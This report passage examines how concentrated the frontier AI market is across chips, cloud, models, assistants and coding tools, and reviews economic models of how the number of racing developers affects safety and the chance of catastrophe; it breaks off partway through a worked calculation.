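# Market concentration among AI developers, its effect on safety, and what smaller jurisdictions can do

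## Which firms lead AI development, and what the dispute is about

Frontier developers are companies that build some of the most capable general-purpose AI models available. As of December 2026, three American firms, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, lead the field. Economists, officials and the firms disagree about whether having so few leaders makes AI safer or more dangerous. Most governments host none of these firms and are instead their customers.

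### The leading developers

OpenAI makes ChatGPT, which still has the most consumer users. Anthropic makes Claude and built its sales on business customers. Its stock market debut in late 2026 was the largest on record and raised $107 billion, including a private placement. Google makes Gemini and builds it into the search engine, phones and office software that people already have. Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, puts third-quarter revenue at $17 billion for Anthropic and $10 billion for OpenAI, and expects OpenAI's heavy losses to leave only Anthropic and Google in contention. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, still counts three leading American firms. Three is the safer count for now, because Pejic is forecasting who can keep raising money rather than comparing today's models.

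Meta and xAI, two other American developers, also spend heavily but sell less than the leaders. Meta is known for its Llama models, and xAI, which is owned by the rocket company SpaceX, makes Grok. Microsoft and Amazon mostly offer their customers other firms' models.

China has no equivalent trio. Gul describes a changing group of dozens of developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot (the maker of Kimi) and Alibaba. Many of them release open-weight models, publishing the trained model's numerical parameters so that anyone with suitable computers can run it. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open-weight models took to match closed models' scores. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and the best-known American entry, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. A Mozilla report covered in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models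 are now just 4 months behind* found a similar gap and far lower prices for open-weight models. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that the gap could grow to nine months as the United States further restricts chip exports and American firms crack down on distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's output.

### From chips to applications

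A model reaches its users through a chain of suppliers. A few firms design and manufacture the chips, and Nvidia designs most of those used for AI. Cloud companies house the chips in data centres and rent out the computing power, or "compute". Developers use that compute to train models on huge collections of text and other data, and to run them. Applications, such as a coding assistant or a bank's customer service tool, use these models. *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a brief from the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, finds obstacles to newcomers at every stage. Chips take years to develop, data centres require enormous capital, data owners sign exclusive deals, and preinstalled applications have an advantage over those that people must find themselves.

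A firm is vertically integrated when it owns several of these stages. Google is the clearest case, with its own chips (called TPUs), cloud, models and products. Anthropic is close to the opposite and has to rent its chips and cloud capacity. In the newsletter article *AI*, Parekh (2026) counts about $800 billion of compute commitments in the prospectus that Anthropic filed before its listing. About $161 billion of that is for systems built on Google's chips, which Anthropic leases through the chip company Broadcom, and another $115 billion goes to Google Cloud. So about a third of the commitments depend on a direct rival's technology.

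Anthropic also rents chips from a second rival, SpaceX's xAI division. According to PitchBook (2026), an investment research firm, it pays $1.25 billion a month for more than 220,000 chips, under a contract that runs to May 2029 but that either side can end with 90 days' notice. PitchBook estimates that an emergency move elsewhere would cost $3 billion to $5 billion. Some firms have also invested in their competitors. Microsoft invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google's parent company, Alphabet, invested in Anthropic. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) shows that its business partners mostly hold non-voting shares, which limits their formal control but doesn't reduce Anthropic's need for their chips. Because of these ties, the number of developers overstates how independent they are.

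### Why costs favour large firms

The standard economic account, by the AI policy economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra, starts with a developer's costs. In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2024), they separate the large fixed cost of training a general model, a smaller fixed cost of adapting it to each use, and a low running cost for each answer. If training costs F, each answer costs c and customers ask for q answers, the average cost of an answer is F/q + c. Suppose training costs $1 billion and an answer costs one cent. A firm that sells a billion answers needs $1.01 per answer to break even, while a firm that sells a hundred billion needs two cents. The same model can also write code, plan holidays and edit contracts, so the firm can spread its training cost across many markets.

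The fixed cost has risen quickly. Korinek and Vipra cite estimates of $100 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2022 and $630 million to train Google's first Gemini model a year later, with about three quarters of the Gemini total spent on compute and the rest on staff. Spending on training compute had roughly tripled every year for fifteen years. Developers kept spending because researchers had found "scaling laws", which predict how much a model improves with more compute and made very large purchases seem less risky.

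Chips and experienced researchers are scarce even for firms with money, which gives an edge to those that can pay early and in bulk. Chip production is slow to expand, and at several steps one company has a near-monopoly. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s First-Mover IPO Edge Set to Widen Lead Over OpenAI* (2026) described the race to list shares as a contest for chips, data centres and talent. Google announced plans to raise $80 billion for its AI buildout, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). An early advantage can also reinforce itself. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) describes a loop in which better models bring in revenue, revenue buys compute, and compute yields better models.

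Anthropic's accounts partly fit the pattern of a firm spreading a fixed cost over more customers. Parekh calculates that the firm spent $2.51 on compute and infrastructure for every dollar of revenue in early 2025, and 48 cents by the second quarter of 2026, when sales had grown about thirtyfold. Cheaper computing would also lower the ratio. But 48 cents is a lot for a software business. Over the year to that quarter, revenue grew by 1,368 percent and compute costs by 300 percent, or roughly 39 cents of extra compute for each extra dollar of sales. Some of that went on training, but serving another customer still costs money. The OECD points out that AI agents, which work through long tasks by themselves, use far more computing per task than a chatbot does.

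In *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) saw a tendency towards natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two. In their 2024 version, they made the milder claim that the market tends towards concentration. By then OpenAI and Google were undercutting each other so heavily that they barely covered their running costs. In both versions, Vipra and Korinek expected a few rich firms at the frontier and many others behind them, which is a fair description of 2026. The frontier may not have shrunk to a single firm partly because, as they suggested in 2023, a market this large can pay for several very expensive models.

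### Terms

Market concentration is how much of a market's sales, users or inputs a few firms hold. If three developers collected 90% of what businesses spent on AI models, that market would be highly concentrated.

Contestability is how easily a new or smaller firm can challenge the leaders, whatever their current market shares. A market can be both concentrated and contestable. The OECD counted 9 developers of language models in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026, but still calls the market highly oligopolistic, meaning dominated by a few sellers. Anthropic is an example of a challenger that has risen. In early 2024, Korinek and Vipra's table of leading developers ranked its best model sixth on a standard knowledge test, behind models from Mistral, Inflection and 01.AI. Its rise also took a great deal of money from Amazon and Google, so it is weaker evidence about the chances of a challenger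 without such backers.

An externality is a harm that a firm's decision causes to people outside the firm. After Meta published Llama's parameters, researchers used them to create prompts that also got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Bard, which harmed Meta's rivals and their users.

Safety investment is the money, computing power, staff and time a developer devotes to preventing harm from its systems, including time spent testing before release. A firm that delays a finished model by six weeks for testing has made a safety investment even if the tests are cheap, because it has given up six weeks of sales. Some decisions are hard to classify. Anthropic restricted its Mythos models to a select group of companies for cybersecurity reasons, but the OECD cites this decision as one that can give those companies an undue competitive advantage.

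### What people disagree about

Critics of market dominance argue that a firm without serious rivals can let quality slip, including safety, because its customers have nowhere else to go. It can spend part of its profits on lobbying until the officials who should control it serve its interests instead, which economists call regulatory capture. Those profits also fund faster development of more powerful and more dangerous models. And if a whole economy runs on one or two models, a single flaw appears everywhere at once.

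People who worry about racing fear too much competition. They argue that a developer that expects a rival to launch next month will cut its tests short, and so will the rival. With fewer firms, each would be under less pressure to launch, have more money for safety research, and bear more of the damage itself if AI went wrong. Governments would also have fewer laboratories to watch. Setting out this view, Vipra and Korinek write that monopoly under a responsible developer is preferable to breakneck competition because it gives society time to understand and regulate the technology.

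Defenders of competition argue that markets reward safety. A company whose AI assistant leaks its files or wrecks its database will switch suppliers if it can, so developers of unsafe products lose sales to safer rivals. The OECD reports that worries about security and safety could become a growing barrier to adoption. Developers that want to win over hesitant customers therefore have a commercial reason to reassure them.

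Advocates of common rules think limits that apply to every competing developer at once matter more than the number of firms or the character of their founders. Without such limits, a careful firm that slows down loses customers to a careless one. Anthropic is a test case because, as a public benefit corporation, it is legally required to balance its shareholders' returns against the responsible development of AI. Yet Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that the firm will not slow frontier development by itself, only together with the rest of the industry. Binding rules were still rare at the start of 2026. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, count 12 companies that in 2025 published or updated safety frameworks, which are developers' own policies for managing risk as their models grow more capable. Most such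 efforts were voluntary, and only a few jurisdictions had begun to write some of the practices into law.

Several of these views are compatible. Vipra and Korinek, for example, want governments both to keep the market open to challengers and to regulate the leaders somewhat like electricity companies. Much of the remaining disagreement depends on who is harmed. Customers can punish a product that harms them but have little reason to punish one that harms strangers, so the case for competition is weakest where externalities are large. The case for fewer firms is weak in a different place, because it is unclear what a developer would do when it faces less competition. It could spend the spare money on testing or on developing its next model sooner.

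### What evidence can address

Market concentration can be assessed from sales, user numbers, prices, the gaps between models, and figures on who supplies the chips and the cloud. The data are incomplete. The OECD finds market shares hard to obtain, and Pejic notes that Google sells much of its business AI inside larger packages, where it never appears as separate spending.

All the evidence on whether concentration changes how safely developers behave is indirect, because nobody can observe the same industry with both few and many leading firms. Economists build race models, in which firms gain by arriving first and must choose between speed and safety, and other models in which safety is a quality that customers pay for. The results of both depend on assumptions that can be wrong. Experimenters have put volunteers into simulated technology races to observe how people actually behave, but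 the stakes are far lower than those a trillion-dollar company faces. Developers' safety spending, and their conduct when a safety concern conflicted with a launch date, are the closest to direct evidence, but they cover a handful of firms over a few years in which much else changed. The record of lobbying also matters, because a firm that writes its own rules can escape control regardless of how many rivals it has.

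In this report, a smaller jurisdiction is a country or region that hosts no leading frontier developer and accounts for a small part of such firms' sales. The OECD warns that economies without much AI capacity of their own are exposed to foreign suppliers' prices, interruptions of service and other countries' export controls. The main evidence on how such governments cope comes from case studies. These cover safety laws and whether foreign developers obeyed them, competition cases and digital taxes and the trade threats that followed, and attempts at sovereign AI, meaning a government's effort to control some of the models, data or computing power its country relies on. Each case happened once, under one set of trade relations, and a tool that worked for a bloc of 450 million people may not work for a country of five million.

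## What market data show about concentration

Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which squares each firm's percentage share of a market and adds up the results. A monopoly scores 10,000 (100 squared), and a market split equally among ten firms scores 1,000. Squaring gives big firms extra weight, so one firm with 40% of the market adds 1,600 points, while four firms with 10% each add a total of 400.

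### Business spending on models

*What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026), a commentary from the American think tank Brookings, calls the market for general-purpose language models an oligopoly. It cites estimates that Anthropic had 40% of the business market at the end of 2025, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Meta, Cohere, Mistral and many smaller developers share the other 12%. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures concentration by adding the squares of firms' market shares. The three largest shares contribute 2,770 points (1,600 + 729 + 441), and the other 12% would add at most 144, if a single firm held all of it. The index is therefore between 2,770 and 2,914. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, here about three and a half.

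The merger guidelines that the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission issued in 2023 class a market as highly concentrated if its Herfindahl-Hirschman index is above 1,800. The 2010 guidelines set the threshold at 2,500, and the index for business spending on AI models exceeds both. The agencies use the threshold to judge mergers. If a merger in a highly concentrated market would raise the index by more than 100 points, they presume that it would harm competition. A firm that raises the index by winning customers does not violate the guidelines.

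The shares come from *2025* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025), a yearly report by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures. The firm surveyed about 500 American business decision-makers, asked what share of their AI work ran on each model, weighted the answers by the scale of each company's use, and checked the results against published accounts. The shares describe only the $12.5 billion spent on APIs, the connections through which a customer's software sends work to a developer's model, but Brookings applies them to the whole $37 billion that businesses spent on generative AI in 2025.

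Menlo has a stake in the result. According to Dataconomy, it is a major investor in Anthropic and led one of its funding rounds. A rival venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz, ranked OpenAI ahead of Anthropic. Its *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race* surveyed 100 executives at large global companies and found that OpenAI received about 56% of these companies' spending on models. Andreessen Horowitz is also an investor in the company it ranked first, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI, but Anthropic is gaining fast*.

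Differences between the samples may explain part of the gap. Menlo's estimate includes start-ups that build applications on other firms' models. Many of those applications write code, a market in which Menlo estimates Anthropic's share at 54% and OpenAI's at 21%. In Pejic's revenue figures for the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic is well ahead overall, so if OpenAI did lead earlier, it no longer does.

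The dispute hardly affects the finding on concentration. OpenAI's 56% share alone adds 3,136 points to the concentration index, so it implies a more concentrated market than Menlo's figures do. If Menlo had overstated Anthropic's share by ten percentage points at OpenAI's expense, the corrected shares would be 30%, 37% and 21%, and their squares would still sum to 2,710.

### The French figure for assistants

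*Avis n° 26-A-05 du 17 juillet 2026* (2026), from France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together had more than 84% of the AI agent sector in May 2026. The authority uses "agent" for both software that carries out tasks by itself and ordinary chat assistants, so the figure includes the ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude chat assistants.

The 84% is also a worldwide figure, not a French one. The authority took it from a press article about research by Sensor Tower, a company that tracks the use of apps and websites. Tech Digest's *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% as AI competition intensifies* gives what appears to be the breakdown: 46.4% for ChatGPT, 27.7% for Gemini and 10.3% for Claude, with every other assistant under 5%. The Nation's *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (2026) describes these as shares of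 monthly users. They give an HHI of a little over 3,000.

User counts are a rough guide to market power because someone who asks one free question a month counts the same as a programmer who pays to run Claude all day. The figures also differ by source. If ChatGPT's 1.1 billion monthly users are 46.4% of the total, Gemini's 27.7% is roughly 660 million people, but Google reported more than 900 million in the same month.

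The third-placed firm is different when the market is measured by time spent. Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026* (2026) finds that ChatGPT, Gemini and the Chinese assistant DeepSeek took nearly 90% of the time people spent in assistant apps in early 2026. Revenue among start-ups, which excludes Google, is even more concentrated, as the title of The Information's *Anthropic and OpenAI's Share of AI Startup Revenues Rises to 89%* indicates. By each measure, two or three firms hold most of the market, though not always the same ones.

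The authority did not define a market as it would in a competition case, where it would have to establish which products customers treat as substitutes. A lawyer who uses Claude to review contracts, for example, might not accept a consumer chatbot instead. A narrower market could be more or less concentrated than the 84% figure indicates.

### The OECD's evidence of rivalry

The OECD has collected the best evidence that the leading developers face competitive pressure. Besides the rise in language-model developers from 9 to 47, it counted 453 active models in April 2026, up from 22 in January 2024. A count of developers gives the smallest laboratory the same weight as OpenAI, so these numbers show that new developers can enter the market but give little indication of whether they win customers.

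The OECD's measure of the "AI Economic Frontier" is more informative. The OECD scores each language model's quality with a weighted index of common benchmark tests and records its price per token, the small chunk of text by which developers charge customers who use the model through the cloud. Each month's frontier consists of the cheapest model at each level of quality.

Suppose model A scores 80 and costs $10 per million tokens, model B scores 80 and costs $4, and model C scores 50 and costs $6. Only B is on the frontier, because A costs more for the same quality and C is worse and more expensive than B. Model D, which scores 40 but costs 20 cents, would also be on the frontier, because no other model of that quality costs less.

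Over about three years, the number of developers with a model on the frontier rose from 2 to 8. They include large technology companies and specialised newcomers, from both the United States and China, and a place on the frontier lasts only a few months. But a developer can reach the frontier with a cheap model, such as model D, so not all eight are contenders for the most capable model, and the most capable models matter most for safety.

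The OECD's price index also adjusts for quality. If a model that scored 50 cost $10 last year and a new model with the same score costs $2, the quality-adjusted price has dropped by 80%, even if the best model still costs as much as before. The index for language models fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, and prices fell sharply for every kind of use, including coding and agents.

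Prices are falling partly because of rivalry and partly because better chips and software make each token cheaper to produce. Even a monopolist would usually pass on some of that saving. Customers' bills, however, have not fallen with the index. Agents can use up to 1,000 times as many tokens as an ordinary task requires, according to research cited by the Autorité de la concurrence. Another study it cites puts the cost of a single answer at 4 cents in 2023 and the average cost of a complex agent job at $1.20 in 2026.

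Still, a secure monopolist would have had little reason to cut prices this fast. The quality gap has narrowed too. The authority, citing Stanford University's *AI Index*, says OpenAI's clear lead in early 2023 shrank as Google, Anthropic and others caught up. Brookings goes further and says the leading firms now sell something close to a commodity, because well-funded competitors soon copy any innovation.

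### Chips, clouds, models and applications

Concentration varies widely along the supply chain. According to figures the OECD cites for the upstream stages, in 2023 Nvidia had 90% of the market for GPUs, the type of chip most used for AI, and three companies had 74% of the cloud market. Nvidia's share alone gives an HHI of 8,100. The three cloud companies' shares would give about 1,825 if equal and more if unequal.

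These figures predate most of the present building boom. The chip figure also covers only GPUs, which excludes Google's TPUs, so Anthropic's huge orders for TPU-based systems could reduce Nvidia's share of all AI chips without changing its share of GPUs. Recent spending suggests that control of data centres remains concentrated. The five largest American technology firms spent $400 billion on capital projects in 2025 and were forecast to spend $660 billion in 2026.

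Applications look much more open. Tully and colleagues estimate that start-ups took 63% of business spending on AI applications in 2025, up from 36% a year earlier. Established firms had the customers and sales teams, but in several fields start-ups released better products sooner. The market for coding tools has already changed leaders. Okta, which manages business logins, dates the first mass success to June 2022, when Microsoft's GitHub Copilot became generally available. Cursor, a start-up, then won over many developers with better features, and Anthropic followed in 2025 with Claude Code. By early 2026, according to figures that Brookings cites, the three products had roughly equal shares and together held more than 70% of the market.

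| Layer | What the figure covers | Leading shares | HHI from the leaders alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | GPUs, 2023 (OECD) | Nvidia 90% | 8,100 |
| Cloud | World market, 2023 (OECD) | Three firms, 74% | At least 1,825 |
| Models | Business API spending, 2025 (Tully and colleagues) | Anthropic 40%, OpenAI 27%, Google 21% | 2,770 |
| Assistants | Monthly users, May 2026 (Tech Digest) | ChatGPT 46.4%, Gemini 27.7%, Claude 10.3% | 3,026 |
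| Coding tools | Early 2026 (Brookings) | Three firms, over 70% | About 1,630 |

Application companies depend on model developers that may also compete with them. Cursor built its business largely on Anthropic's models and now competes with Anthropic's own coding tool. Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use its services to build a competing product, and Brookings argues that Anthropic could invoke this rule against almost any coding, legal or financial application. Google and OpenAI have similar but somewhat narrower terms. In 2025, when OpenAI was about to buy the coding start-up Windsurf, Anthropic cut off Windsurf's access to Claude.

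For now, a company that loses one supplier can switch to another. Brookings lists the alternatives as the other two leaders and cheap Chinese open-weight models, which start-ups use widely but large companies seldom do. That protection depends on the leaders not all shutting out the same customers, and there is a real possibility that they will as all three move into business applications. Governments can also interrupt supply. According to the Autorité de la concurrence, the US government ordered Anthropic on 12 June 2026 to cut off all non-Americans from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most capable models at the time. The government lifted the restrictions a few weeks later.

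### Investments and partnerships

The HHI treats every firm as separate, although Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all invested in developers whose models compete with their own. If Google controlled Anthropic, their combined share of business spending would be 61%, and the index would rise from 2,770 to 4,450. Google does not control Anthropic, and the two compete hard for the same customers, so 4,450 is an upper limit. True concentration is somewhere between the two figures, but nobody outside the firms can say exactly where.

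Developers form these partnerships because they need far more computing power than they can easily build themselves. OpenAI began with Microsoft in 2019 and now also has agreements with Google, Amazon and the specialist cloud company CoreWeave, and with the chip designers Nvidia and AMD. Anthropic has agreements with Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia, and added one with SpaceX in May 2026 so it could raise Claude's usage limits. Developers need computing power to run models as well as to train them. The Autorité de la concurrence cites an estimate that running models for users could take about two thirds of AI computing power in 2026, up from one third in 2023. A developer that rents its chips therefore pays its rivals more as use of its models grows.

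Cloud companies also sell access to AI models through their marketplaces. The authority checked which of five cloud marketplaces carried each leading model on 1 June 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 was on all three American marketplaces, run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. OpenAI's GPT-5 was on Amazon's and Microsoft's but not Google's. Google's Gemini 3 and Amazon's Nova were each available only on their developer's own marketplace. So developers that own a cloud offer their best models only there, while the others sell through competitors. None of the American closed models was on the two French marketplaces, Scaleway and OVH, though both carried open-weight models from OpenAI and Meta.

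Other deals give AI developers access to the public. Apple has chosen Google's Gemini for its new version of Siri, Samsung's phones come with Perplexity, and the messaging service Telegram has built xAI's Grok into its search bar. One company told the authority that the main obstacle for an assistant is often reaching users, not the capability of its model.

It is hard to say whether the partnerships make the market more or less competitive. Without them, OpenAI and Anthropic could hardly have become leaders, and Google might have faced no rival of its own size. OpenAI has also spread its business over several suppliers, so each has less power over it. But a cloud company that hosts, sells and partly owns a developer has several ways to favour it or put pressure on it. The French authority recommends particular vigilance about such stakes and agreements.

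### How a market can be concentrated and contested at once

The HHI records how large the leading firms are at one point in time, but not whether they were the same firms a year before. Menlo's estimates for the business market, including those in *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* (Tully, Das and colleagues, 2025), show how much the market can change while its HHI stays similar.

| Share of the business market | 2023 | Mid-2025 | End of 2025 |
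|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 50% | 25% | 27% |
| Anthropic | 12% | 32% | 40% |
| Google | 7% | 20% | 21% |
| All others | 31% | 23% | 12% |
| HHI from these three firms | 2,693 | 2,049 | 2,770 |

OpenAI lost nearly half its share in two years and Anthropic more than tripled its own, yet the index finished close to where it began. Customers' software connects to every model in much the same way, so switching suppliers can be fairly easy. Many customers also use more than one supplier. In the Andreessen Horowitz survey, 78% of companies used OpenAI's models and 44% used Anthropic's, so at least 22% used both. Assistants also lack the direct network effects that keep people on social media, because users gain little from their friends using the same assistant.

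The bottom half of the table is less encouraging, because the combined market share of developers outside the top three fell from 31% to 12%. The leaders were taking customers from smaller developers as well as from each other, so competition for first place intensified among a shrinking group. Spending understates the role of cheap models, because a developer that handles the same amount of work at a tenth of the price gets a tenth of the revenue. But price can't account for the whole decline, since cheap open-weight models were available throughout the period.

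The French authority's findings fit this pattern. It found that starting an assistant is easier than training a model, because a newcomer can rent a model or download an open-weight one. Amazon's marketplace offers more than 100 models and Google's more than 200. Growing is harder, because Google can preinstall Gemini on Android phones, Microsoft can put Copilot inside Word and Excel, and Meta can offer its assistant to WhatsApp's 3 billion users. A newcomer has to win users one at a time, and its computing bill rises as it gains them.

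The small number of firms and the close rivalry between them have opposite effects on safety. An inspector who wanted to monitor the most capable systems would have only a few companies to visit. But a company that can lose half its market share in two years is still under competitive pressure, so high concentration has not yet eased that pressure as people worried about racing hope it will.

### Signs that leadership is becoming permanent

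Turnover at the frontier is probably the earliest sign to watch. A place on the OECD's frontier now lasts a few months. If the same two or three developers held its high-quality end for several years, the market would be fundamentally different, whatever the HHI. The time open-weight models take to match closed ones is a similar sign. If it grew from about three months to the nine that Ahmed reports as possible, the leaders would have much more room to raise prices or slow down.

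Comparing prices with costs can help show how much competition AI developers face. If computing kept getting cheaper but quality-adjusted prices stopped falling, the leading developers would be keeping the savings, which firms under strong competitive pressure can't do for long. Profit margins alone are ambiguous because growth can also raise them.

The authority found that consumers and businesses often use several assistants side by side, but moving all their work from one to another is harder. A person who leaves an assistant loses its memory of earlier conversations, and a company has to retrain staff and reconnect its software, sometimes partway through a multi-year contract. In 2026 Anthropic and Google introduced tools that import the information a rival's assistant has stored about a user, but these work only as long as the rival allows the export. A fall in the share of customers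 who use more than one supplier, or who change supplier in a given year, would be a warning that customers are becoming locked in, even if the leaders' market shares stayed the same.

The combined share of firms outside the top three is simpler to track. Another drop from 12% would suggest that the market is closing to new firms, while a newcomer that reached 10% without money from Google, Amazon or Microsoft would be strong evidence that it is still open.

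## Economic models of firms racing to build advanced AI

Race models describe close rivalry among a few leading firms. In most of these models, adding rivals makes the race more dangerous, to a degree that depends on what the firms know about each other and what they stand to lose.

### Teams that trade safety for a better chance of winning

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Later authors have built on the model or disputed it. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. It then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so a team with no precautions scores one point more than it would with complete safety. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability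 1 − s.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e = 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that trims its safety by a tiny amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by µ, and winning in a rival's place is worth s × e to it. The cost is a slightly higher risk of disaster if it wins, which happens one time in n when there are n teams. In equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice, the gain equals the cost:

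se/µ = 1/n, which gives s = µ/(en), up to the maximum of 1.

Safety falls as the number of competing teams grows. Only the winner's safety shortcuts matter, and a team with more rivals is less likely to win. It therefore expects to lose less by taking shortcuts, while the advantage they give stays the same.

The table shows the chance of disaster that their formulas give when µ is 2 and e is 1.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
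|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge makes this race more dangerous because a team that knows it is weak takes risks to compensate. When all teams know every team's capability, the strongest always wins, but its lead limits how safe it can be. Its safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by e. At e = 1, a leader ahead by 0.5 chooses a safety level of 0.5, and one ahead by 0.1 chooses 0.1. Having fewer teams improves safety here mainly because the top two tend to be further apart, so a merger between two leading developers would do little good if a third was close behind.

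More teams usually mean more danger, but five teams are safer than two when ability matters far more than cutting corners (µ = 10) and teams know only their own capability. The chance of disaster is then 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team seldom beats four others.

The finding about knowledge depends on the extreme assumption that even the smallest lead guarantees victory. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) included luck, so that a small lead only improves the odds of winning. They found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead improves those odds more. Revealing capabilities could also make a race safer or more dangerous, because rivals compete less if they learn that they are far apart but cut corners if they learn that they are level.

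### Racing at an expected loss

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. In the model, each firm divides a budget between speed and safety. If more firms share the same total resources, the industry spends more of them on speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause disaster when it does.

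They also found that above a critical number of firms, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the winner earns 100 and there is a 10% chance of a disaster in which every firm would lose 300, an expected loss of 30 each. Two firms with equal chances of winning would each expect 50 from the prize, for a net gain of 20. With three firms, the expected net gain falls to about 3 each, and with four it becomes a loss of 5.

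All four firms would prefer that nobody built AGI. But each does better by staying in the race, because a firm that drops out while the other three carry on still faces the expected loss of 30 and gives up its 25 of expected prize money. Dziuda gave this explanation in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. The article adds that this helps explain why some AI executives warn of catastrophe while spending billions on the technology. Such executives may also sincerely want regulation, because a rule that binds their rivals too relieves the pressure on them.

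Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also lowers the risk of disaster when there are fewer firms than the critical number, but raises it when there are more. A firm deciding whether to hurry compares winning now with staying in the race. Below the critical number of firms, AGI is worth having on average, so staying in the race becomes more valuable as AGI gets closer. The firm then gains less from taking the lead and can put a larger share of its budget into safety. Above the critical number, a firm that stays in the race expects a loss from AGI. Extra resources bring that loss closer, and only the prize for winning can offset it, so the firm shifts further towards speed.

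This complicates one of the most popular proposals, restricting developers' computing power. A restriction would delay AGI, but if there were only a few firms, it could also make AGI less safe. Dziuda suggests combining policies that limit the number of competitors with support for those that remain. A merger, for example, could bring the industry back below the critical number of firms.

A firm can also help by committing to a slower and safer course, because in this model its rivals respond by slowing down too. This works only if rivals believe the commitment, and a firm whose investors expect growth may struggle to convince them. Another option is a public project that puts safety first, similar to the Swiss effort. UChicago News reports that such a project could provide a safer route to AGI and encourage private firms to be more careful. A project too small to have any chance of reaching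 AGI first would presumably influence them much less.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues claim only that these policies help in some circumstances. The critical number of firms depends on how large the prize and the disaster would be, and nobody knows whether three leading firms is above or below it.

### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much rivalry speeds up development. The model covers a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses what share of its computing power to use for making models more capable. A fixed 5% goes to safety research, and the rest is used to serve customers.

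Two incentives push each laboratory to move faster than is best for the industry as a whole. First, a catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the value of all of them, but each considers only its own share of the risk it creates, which is a third if there are three laboratories. Second, laboratories compete for commercial leadership, and one that arrives early takes it from a rival, so the industry as a whole gains nothing.

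Gan measures both forces by asking how much safety a laboratory demands in return for one more month of delay. Hazard is the monthly rate of catastrophe, and adding it up over the takeoff period gives the cumulative hazard. A racing laboratory accepts another month only if that month lowers the cumulative hazard by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Here N is the number of laboratories, r is the monthly discount rate, which reflects a preference for earlier profits, π is the prize's share of the industry's final value, and κ measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning the prize. Gan uses N = 3, r = 0.25%, π = 0.5 and κ = 0.075. At that κ, a year's head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by about 2.5. With these values, the sum is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month.

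Under a common rule that sets the same research share for every laboratory, the threshold is only r, or 0.25%, because one of them wins the prize whatever the pace and the industry as a whole takes all of the danger into account. A racing laboratory therefore requires a safety gain 33 times as large before it will wait another month.

| Situation | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
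|---|---|---|---|
| Two laboratories racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three laboratories racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five laboratories racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three laboratories, with a prize that ignores who is first | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The common rule behind the 69-month figure nearly bans capability research for several years, while safety research continues and computers improve. A rule that could delay arrival by only a year would leave the chance of catastrophe at 47%, not far below the 53% for two racing laboratories.

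However, the figure for two laboratories is a poor guide to the effects of a merger. Gan gives each laboratory its own computing power, so going from three laboratories to two removes a third of the industry's chips, as if one laboratory had closed. A merged firm would keep both partners' chips. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues hold the industry's total resources fixed, which is closer to a merger, and they also find that development is slower with fewer firms.

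Gan's formula for the arrival date shows why the common rule has to be so severe. If laboratories spend a share x of their computing power on capability research, the takeoff lasts T months, where

2^(T/12) = 1 + √(50%/x) × (2^(18/12) − 1).

The 12 comes from Gan's assumption that research capacity doubles every 12 months. Computing power doubles every six months, so it quadruples in a year, but quadrupling it only doubles the pace of research. This is also why the formula has a square root. The 18 and the 50% come from the baseline race.

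Halving the share from 50% to 25% works out as follows:

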